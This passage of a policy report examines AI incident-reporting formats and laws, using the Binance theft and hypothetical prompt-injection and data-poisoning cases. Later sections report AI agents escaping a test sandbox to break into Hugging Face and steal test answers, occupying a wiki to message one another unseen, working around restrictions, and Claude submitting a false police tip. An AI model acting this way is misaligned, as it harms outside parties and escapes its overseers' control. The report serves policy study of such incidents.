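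ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes how people would find such reports. It proposes directories that anyone can publish, rather than a central database. Each resource listed in a directory may be a collection of incidents, a specification, another directory or supplementary information. An entry needs only five details: the format version, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact. Servers can copy one another's directories. ETSI modelled this on Global CVE, a decentralised system for vulnerability identifiers supported by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

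A decentralised system doesn't depend on one government's funding, which was a worry for the CVE programme in 2025. But nobody is responsible for removing duplicates, so the same theft could appear in five collections. ETSI defines an identifier for AI incidents in Part 1, yet the common record in Part 2 has no field for it. Researchers counting incidents would therefore have to match titles and descriptions by hand.

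### The security record that has yet to appear

While preparing Part 1, ETSI's committee found a basic difference between the information needed for AI safety and for AI security. Part 3 of the series, the "Security Container", is meant to cover the information needed for security, but it appears to be unpublished. The committee's web page, *TC SAI*, featured the first two parts but not the third in June 2026, and there was no sign of a published text by early December.

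Bieringer and colleagues describe their taxonomy's connection to ETSI's work somewhat inconsistently. Their abstract presents the taxonomy as the scientific basis of "an established industry standard", but they later discuss what could follow "if our taxonomy gains acceptance as an ETSI standard". They date the selection of their proposal to late 2025, but ETSI had already announced the AICIE project in August, according to *LS/i on new work item in ETSI TC SAI* (2025), a listing from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

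The published parts show little direct influence from the taxonomy. Neither lists it in its numbered references, and Part 2 follows the OECD almost field by field. This is most likely because ETSI chose the taxonomy as the basis for Part 3. Part 3 is still planned, so nobody can yet check how much of the taxonomy it will use. The table compares the taxonomy with the common record.

| Information | Taxonomy | ETSI's common record |
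|---|---|---|
| Incident identifier | Yes | No field |
| Model version | Yes | Optional, as the product's name and version |
| System prompt | Yes | No field |
| Attack method | Yes | No field |
| Who had access | Yes | No field |
| Security measures in place | Yes | No field |
| Attacker's intent | Yes | Partly: an optional field for unintended or wrongful use |
| Severity | No field | Required |
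| Country and industry | No field | Optional |
| Steps to reproduce the incident | No field | Optional |
| Response to the incident | No field | Optional |
| How often the attack works | No field | No field |

The two formats complement each other. If ETSI adopted the taxonomy for Part 3 and linked it to the common record, there would be a place for most of this information. The success rate would still be missing, although the 2025 proposal for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI does have reporters state how often bad output appears. ETSI cites that proposal's report form in an annex to Part 2.

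### The ISO/IEC draft

The OECD also asked the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to turn its framework into a standard, ISO/IEC 25870. In workshop slides, project editor Michael Garris described a working draft with 36 data elements, the largest group of which describes harm (Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*). The draft is meant to stay compatible with the OECD framework, so programs should be able to convert the fields it shares with ETSI's record from one format to the other. The target date for publication is October 2027, but in June 2026 ISO still listed the project at an early stage.

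Laws and contracts have to settle which incidents people must report, who must report them and to whom, since the draft doesn't specify this. BSI also notes that the framework isn't meant to prove that an AI system caused an incident, which would take an investigation by the appropriate authority.

The formats differ on what an incident is. Under the taxonomy, fooling a face-recognition check is probably not an incident if a bank clerk then stops the fraud. Under ETSI's definitions, it would be a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Under the definition Garris gives for the ISO/IEC draft, it would be an incident, because that definition includes events that "can result in harm". A company could report the same facts in all three formats and count a different number of incidents in each. Software that converts the fields can't remove this difference unless each report also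 states whether harm occurred.

### Whether attacks need different fields from accidents

An article on the OECD's website, *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, argues that the OECD framework lacks information that security teams need. The article gives its writers' views, not the OECD's. The writers also co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, the position paper that sets out seven differences between AI and other software.

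Their main example is a face-recognition camera. If it fails to recognise people with certain features as human, it harms them, and the supplier needs to know who is affected and how the camera fails. If burglars alter their faces to get past the same camera, the supplier also needs to know how easily others could do it, how many people know the trick and which other products share the camera's components.

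A report needs these facts to help people decide when to publish. A public warning mostly helps defenders if many attackers already know a method, but if few know it, the supplier may want to repair the fault first. The paper also warns against asking for too much information. Someone reporting an injury caused by a robot shouldn't have to answer pages of questions about attacks if none occurred.

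They suggest either adding security fields that apply only to attacks, or flagging attacks and handling them in a parallel process. Adding fields seems better, because people often don't know at first whether there was an attacker, as with the driverless-vehicle errors in the 2022 practitioner survey. Someone could file such a case as an accident and fill in the security fields if evidence of an attack turned up. With a parallel process, the case would have to move from one team to another, and the writers accept that this would need a clear route.

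### The Binance theft as a test case

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report of 3 November:

1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed the malware and gave him a new computer and new credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he worked on and with whom.
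2. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, the engineer received a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used the compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems used by two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five online wallets, and then they moved on to other currencies.

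By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

The table uses public accounts to fill in the main fields of the taxonomy and of ETSI's common record. The entry on Binance's response comes from *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026).

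| Field | Format | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Both | June to 29 October 2026; AI tool used on 20 October |
| Relationship of the AI system to the incident | ETSI | Contributing factor |
| Severity | ETSI | Serious incident |
| Harm | Both | Economic: about $6.3 billion stolen, part of it since frozen or intercepted |
| Supporting material | ETSI | Binance's incident report |
| Response | ETSI | Rebuilt systems; withdrew the affected engineers' credentials |
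| Model type and version | Taxonomy | **Unknown** |
| Intended use of the AI tool | Taxonomy | **Unknown**, beyond internal use |
| System prompt | Taxonomy | **Unknown** |
| Attack method against the AI tool | Taxonomy | **Unknown** |
| Who had access to the tool | Taxonomy | The attackers, through an engineer's computer; other access **unknown** |
| Security measures on the tool | Taxonomy | **Unknown** |
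| Attacker's intent | Taxonomy | Deliberate theft |
| Effect on the tool's confidentiality, integrity or availability | Taxonomy | **Unknown** |
| Whether other systems could be affected | Taxonomy | Possibly; depends on the method |

News reports contain enough information to complete all eight required ETSI fields. Most of the unknown entries are in the taxonomy's fields, and another company would need this missing information to judge whether its own AI tools could be used in the same way. Binance may have the information and good reasons not to publish it while the investigation continues. A confidential report to a coordinating body could include it.

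"Contributing factor" is a judgement. The attackers had to compromise two computers before they used the AI tool, and they needed stolen credentials afterwards. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, considered the use of the victim's own AI the only new element, and said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that every other step used conventional methods and that "None of it required a model". A reporter who relied on headlines might instead choose "direct cause", because the headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames vibe coding, the practice of writing software by telling an AI what to produce.

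#### Does it count as an AI security incident?

There was an attacker and harm, but public accounts do not show whether the attack affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI tool.

The attackers may have planted instructions that the tool read and followed. That would be prompt injection, and it would have damaged the tool's integrity. Or they may have typed ordinary requests on the engineer's computer, and the tool responded as it would have to the engineer. If it also gave them internal information, one could call this a loss of confidentiality. But by that reasoning, almost any break-in would become an AI security incident once most employees have an AI assistant on their computers.

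Under the taxonomy, it is unclear whether the theft counts as an AI security incident. The field on intent lists "unauthorized use of the AI system" as an example, which favours including the theft, but the definition of an incident also requires an effect on one of the three security properties. If the tool was an agent, the taxonomy doesn't yet cover it. For now, the fairest classification is a possible AI security incident.

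Whether the theft counts changes any total of losses by $6.3 billion, about 80 times the $77 million lost in the Chinese tax fraud. If it counts, it is evidence of the fourth grade, documented harm. A database that published a total without explaining its decision on this entry would mislead readers, whether or not it included the theft.

Better fields also can't capture facts that nobody reports. Segal pointed out that an employee who suspects a job interview was fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to interviewing elsewhere on a company laptop. Segal didn't know whether this happened at Binance, but the incentive exists at any company whose staff look for other jobs. Segal suggested that employers announce in advance that they won't punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

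## Reporting laws and voluntary sharing schemes

A company that reports an attack on its own AI may have to answer to regulators, customers and courts, so it has good reason not to report it unless the law requires it. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). By December 2026, California had joined them, and New York and Illinois were about to. Most of these laws require a report only after serious harm, so they don't cover many of the attacks that other companies could learn from.

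### What the laws require, and from when

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or keep a water supply running safely. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must report any "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four outcomes:

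- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it is still hard to say which providers would have to report, because the EU has postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in July 2026, delayed those rules but did not change Article 73's date. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act.

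The Act required the European Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined.

Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines for companies that sign it. Signatories report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send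 updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The law firm BCLP says the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. The Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI, along with remote services that a product needs in order to work. A chatbot that exists only as a website may therefore fall outside it. The Act's reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the rest of the law (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Until then, companies had mostly disclosed vulnerabilities voluntarily, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

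In the United States, no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test and attacked somebody. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the state laws that partly fill the gap. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. All three require developers of "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power, to report "critical safety incidents".

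| Law | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A national authority, or the AI Office for many systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model | No |
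| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected products; to some extent, stewards of open-source software | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report | National response teams and the EU agency ENISA, through one platform | No, but the manufacturer must inform affected users |
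| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | No, only anonymised annual summaries |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | The state, which is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services | No |

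Almost all of these duties fall on the companies that make AI. A company that only uses it, such as Binance with its internal tool, usually has no duty to report under any of the five. The Binance theft, at $6.3 billion, was well above the $1 billion of damage mentioned in the state laws, but those laws bind the model's developer, who may never find out what thieves did with the model at a customer's company.

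One provision of Article 73 addresses a difficulty peculiar to AI, which is finding the cause of an incident afterwards. Before telling the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of what went wrong. This preserves evidence, but it may conflict with the need to fix a vulnerability quickly. The provider can reduce the delay by sending an incomplete report first and completing it later.

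### Three attacks and five laws

Three hypothetical events make the laws easier to compare. In the first, a developer finds planted documents in its training data and removes them before releasing the model. In the second, a rival uses fake accounts to collect millions of a model's answers for distillation. In the third, an attacker's email makes an AI office assistant send the attacker a company's internal documents. The answers below about how the laws apply are interpretations, because no court has ruled on cases like these.

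| Law | Poisoned dataset caught before release | Large distillation campaign | Prompt injection that leaks company data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | No | No | Only if the assistant is a high-risk system and the leak causes one of the four listed harms |
| Article 55 and the Code | No report | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, unless the attacker could also endanger products already on sale | Probably not | Yes, if the assistant is part of a product sold in the EU |
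| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No |

The poisoned dataset triggers no reporting duty, because the AI Act excludes development work on a model before it reaches the market and nobody has been harmed. But another company may have downloaded the same dataset and missed the planted documents, so a warning could be more useful here than in the other two cases.

It is less clear whether the reporting rules cover the distillation campaign. No one has died or been injured, and the attackers took answers rather than weights. A supplier might argue that it suffered serious harm to property, but nobody has shown how much any supplier lost. The case for reporting is stronger under the Code if the attackers exploited a technical fault, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did, because that could count as a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published accounts of distillation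 without any legal duty to do so, but they had something to gain by complaining, unlike a company that discloses it has let poisoned data into its pipeline.

The Cyber Resilience Act fits the document leak best, because it requires manufacturers to report exploitation whether or not anyone is injured. The manufacturer would have to send a warning within 24 hours. If the documents contained personal data, the company that lost them might also have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. Whether Article 55 requires a report depends on whether the fault lay in a general-purpose model or in the product around it, and on whether the breach was serious enough.

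Even if Aim Security had found EchoLeak in October 2026 instead of January 2025, the Cyber Resilience Act would not have required a report, because the only known attackers were researchers testing the product. EchoLeak would still have become public only because Microsoft chose to publish it.

### Serious events without serious harm

The best evidence on how these triggers work in practice comes from incidents in 2026 in which AI systems attacked others without being told to. In flaw-reporting terms, these were AI flaws. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. The agents escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal the test answers.

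Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether this would count as a critical safety incident under the three state laws, which define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

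The break-in might meet the first condition, but it is unclear whether the agents tried to hide anything or merely used every means available to solve the task. It probably meets the second, because a test of hacking skills isn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is the most doubtful, since the damage was limited and the link to a future disaster is remote. A developer would have to settle all three points before knowing whether it had to report, even though a report would help settle them.

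Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think this is unclear, because the break-in led to none of the four outcomes the Act lists. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* also raises the question of when the duty begins, since Article 55 applies once a model is on the market and OpenAI said an unreleased model was mainly responsible.

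OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office anyway. It also reported a second incident, in which its agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to message one another. Outside researchers discovered this activity, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had caught through monitoring. Nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, so even the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting it. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when this second report arrived.

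A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report in a third case, which Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* calls the "RubyGems" incident, although the company and the Commission were in contact. OpenAI therefore reported two events that it may not have had to report, but did not formally report this one. The reporting threshold is so vague that companies largely decide for themselves whether to report.

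The Code goes a little further than the Act on near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found that the term appears nowhere in the Act but three times in the Code, where a near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its risks or update its documents. Signatories don't have to report near misses, however. A developer that caught poisoned data before release might have to revise its safety framework without other developers hearing about the problem.

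#### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

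In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have misled nobody, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026).

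There was no attacker, so this was not an AI security incident. As far as the published facts show, it wasn't a serious incident under the AI Act or a critical safety incident under SB 53 either, so no reporting deadline applied. But the police had an interest in hearing about it early. If the tip had looked more credible, detectives might have spent those two months following it up, or questioned an innocent person.

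A legal deadline would have solved only part of this problem. The two months include both the time before Anthropic noticed the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't address slow detection. Reports made under these deadlines also go to a regulator, whereas in this case the people running the website most needed the information.

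### Sharing without a legal duty

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, says that people confuse incident reporting with information sharing. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines reporting as a formal notice to a government authority about a particular event, and sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments for learning and prevention. The distinction is useful because a sharing scheme can accept near misses without deciding whether anyone broke the law.

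MITRE, which runs the CVE programme and the ATLAS catalogue, launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 with more than 15 companies. Anyone can submit an incident through its website, and MITRE considers organisations that do so for membership. Members receive protected, anonymised data about incidents on AI systems in use, which gives companies a reason to contribute. But outsiders can't easily tell how many incidents the scheme has received, or whether anyone has fixed a system because of it. Anonymous reports may also lack the product details that other companies need, as in the 32-incident collection.

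A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), covers more kinds of event. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, formed the week before, published a draft on 4 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents, misbehaviour by agents and near misses to the alliance, which would analyse the reports and notify others. The scheme would cover both the poisoned dataset and the false police tip.

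The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced SAFE as a draft for discussion, so there was no record of use to examine at the time. Its weak point is legal protection. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of the security teams who drafted it, but it will be harder to get a company's lawyers to agree when a report could be used against the company in court.

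### The case for making reports compulsory

Voluntary schemes receive reports only from companies willing to share them, and the companies with the most embarrassing incidents are probably the least willing. The resulting collection is therefore small and biased. Arnold and Llerena add that developers know far more about their models than governments do, and that compulsory reports would narrow this gap while there is still little agreement on how dangerous the technology is.

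Two recent cases show that voluntary disclosure can be slow. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta, who describe both cases, note that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws. The existing laws might therefore not have made disclosure faster in these cases.

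How much a duty would help depends heavily on its trigger. Let v be the share of noticed attacks that companies report voluntarily, r the share that the law makes reportable, and c the share of reportable attacks that companies actually report. The overall share reported is then

r × c + (1 − r) × v

Suppose that companies voluntarily report 10% of the attacks they notice, and report 90% of those that the law requires them to. If the law covers only the most harmful 2% of the attacks they notice, the share reported rises from 10% to 11.6%. If it covers half of the attacks, the share rises to 50%. A law with a very high threshold can be valuable for the events it covers, but it will hardly improve statistics on attacks in general.

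Reporting rules also differ in what a report must contain. In *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (January 2025), Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed that every report cover the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. They had earlier argued for combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, which would not explain how OpenAI's agents escaped or how difficult it was to stop them. The EU Code is closer to the CSET proposal because signatories must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause.

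Aviation is the usual model for this kind of reporting. International rules require countries to investigate serious near misses as well as accidents, in order to prevent future ones rather than assign blame. The United States also has a confidential reporting system for pilots and other staff. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The system has collected reports for decades, which is decent evidence that people will admit mistakes if doing so protects them.

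Differences between aviation and AI limit the comparison. A pilot who reports a near miss risks losing a licence, whereas an AI developer may risk lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. Airlines also fly a limited number of well-documented aircraft types, so when investigators find a fault in one aircraft, they can often tell which others need checking. A fault in one language model may or may not appear in the next version, or in a product that gives the model different instructions.

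### What compulsory reporting can cost

One leak can create several reporting duties. Suppose a bank's AI assistant, sold as part of an office package, exposes customers' files to an attacker. The software's manufacturer may have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, while the bank reports the loss of personal data to one authority and the computer incident to its financial supervisor. The staff writing these reports may also be trying to stop the leak.

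Lawmakers have reduced the overlap in places. Where other EU laws already impose equivalent duties on a provider, Article 73 requires extra reports only about breaches of fundamental rights. For financial firms, A&O Shearman gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that the Cyber Resilience Act uses one platform for reports from every EU country. The three American states share a definition, but a developer covered by all of them would have to meet the 72-hour deadline, which makes California's 15 days less useful.

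Companies also fear that a report will be held against them. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the Commission's reporting template makes the same point, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission's later step as a request to OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed. Regulators need to follow up on reports, but the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete information. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against reporting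 anything that the law doesn't clearly cover.

A partial remedy would be to bar anyone from using a company's prompt and honest report as evidence against it. The company could still be punished for poor security. This would copy part of the aviation bargain without giving AI developers immunity, but people harmed by an incident might lose evidence they needed for a claim.

Leaked reports can help attackers. The risk is greatest under the Cyber Resilience Act, because manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours, usually before they have a fix. At least one attacker already knows about the vulnerability by then, but most don't, and a platform that collects such warnings from across Europe is an attractive target. According to a European Commission page on the law, the response team that receives a report may delay passing it to other countries on justified security grounds. AI suppliers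 may have no complete fix for prompt injection, so the authorities could hold a working attack for months. An early warning needs to identify the product and the kind of attack, but it rarely needs to include the exact text that worked.

The strongest objection may be that somebody has to read the reports. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Reading incident reports is only one of the Office's jobs. The CVE Program already has trouble with duplicate and false reports about ordinary software. A lower threshold for AI incidents would bring in near misses, but also many reports that nobody has time to assess.

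Some state laws also restrict what an agency can do with the information. Arnold and Llerena criticise limits on sharing companies' assessments of how they use their own models internally, because these limits leave potentially important findings with a state agency that has little authority to act on them. They propose letting officials share this information with national governments and, where appropriate, vulnerable companies.

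To keep the work manageable, they suggest quick notices for the few events that need an urgent response and periodic reports for most of the rest, with companies allowed to combine and anonymise cases. A quarterly summary would be a much better way to count attacks than news stories, but it would be much less useful to a company that had downloaded the same poisoned dataset as another company, because it would need a warning before training starts.
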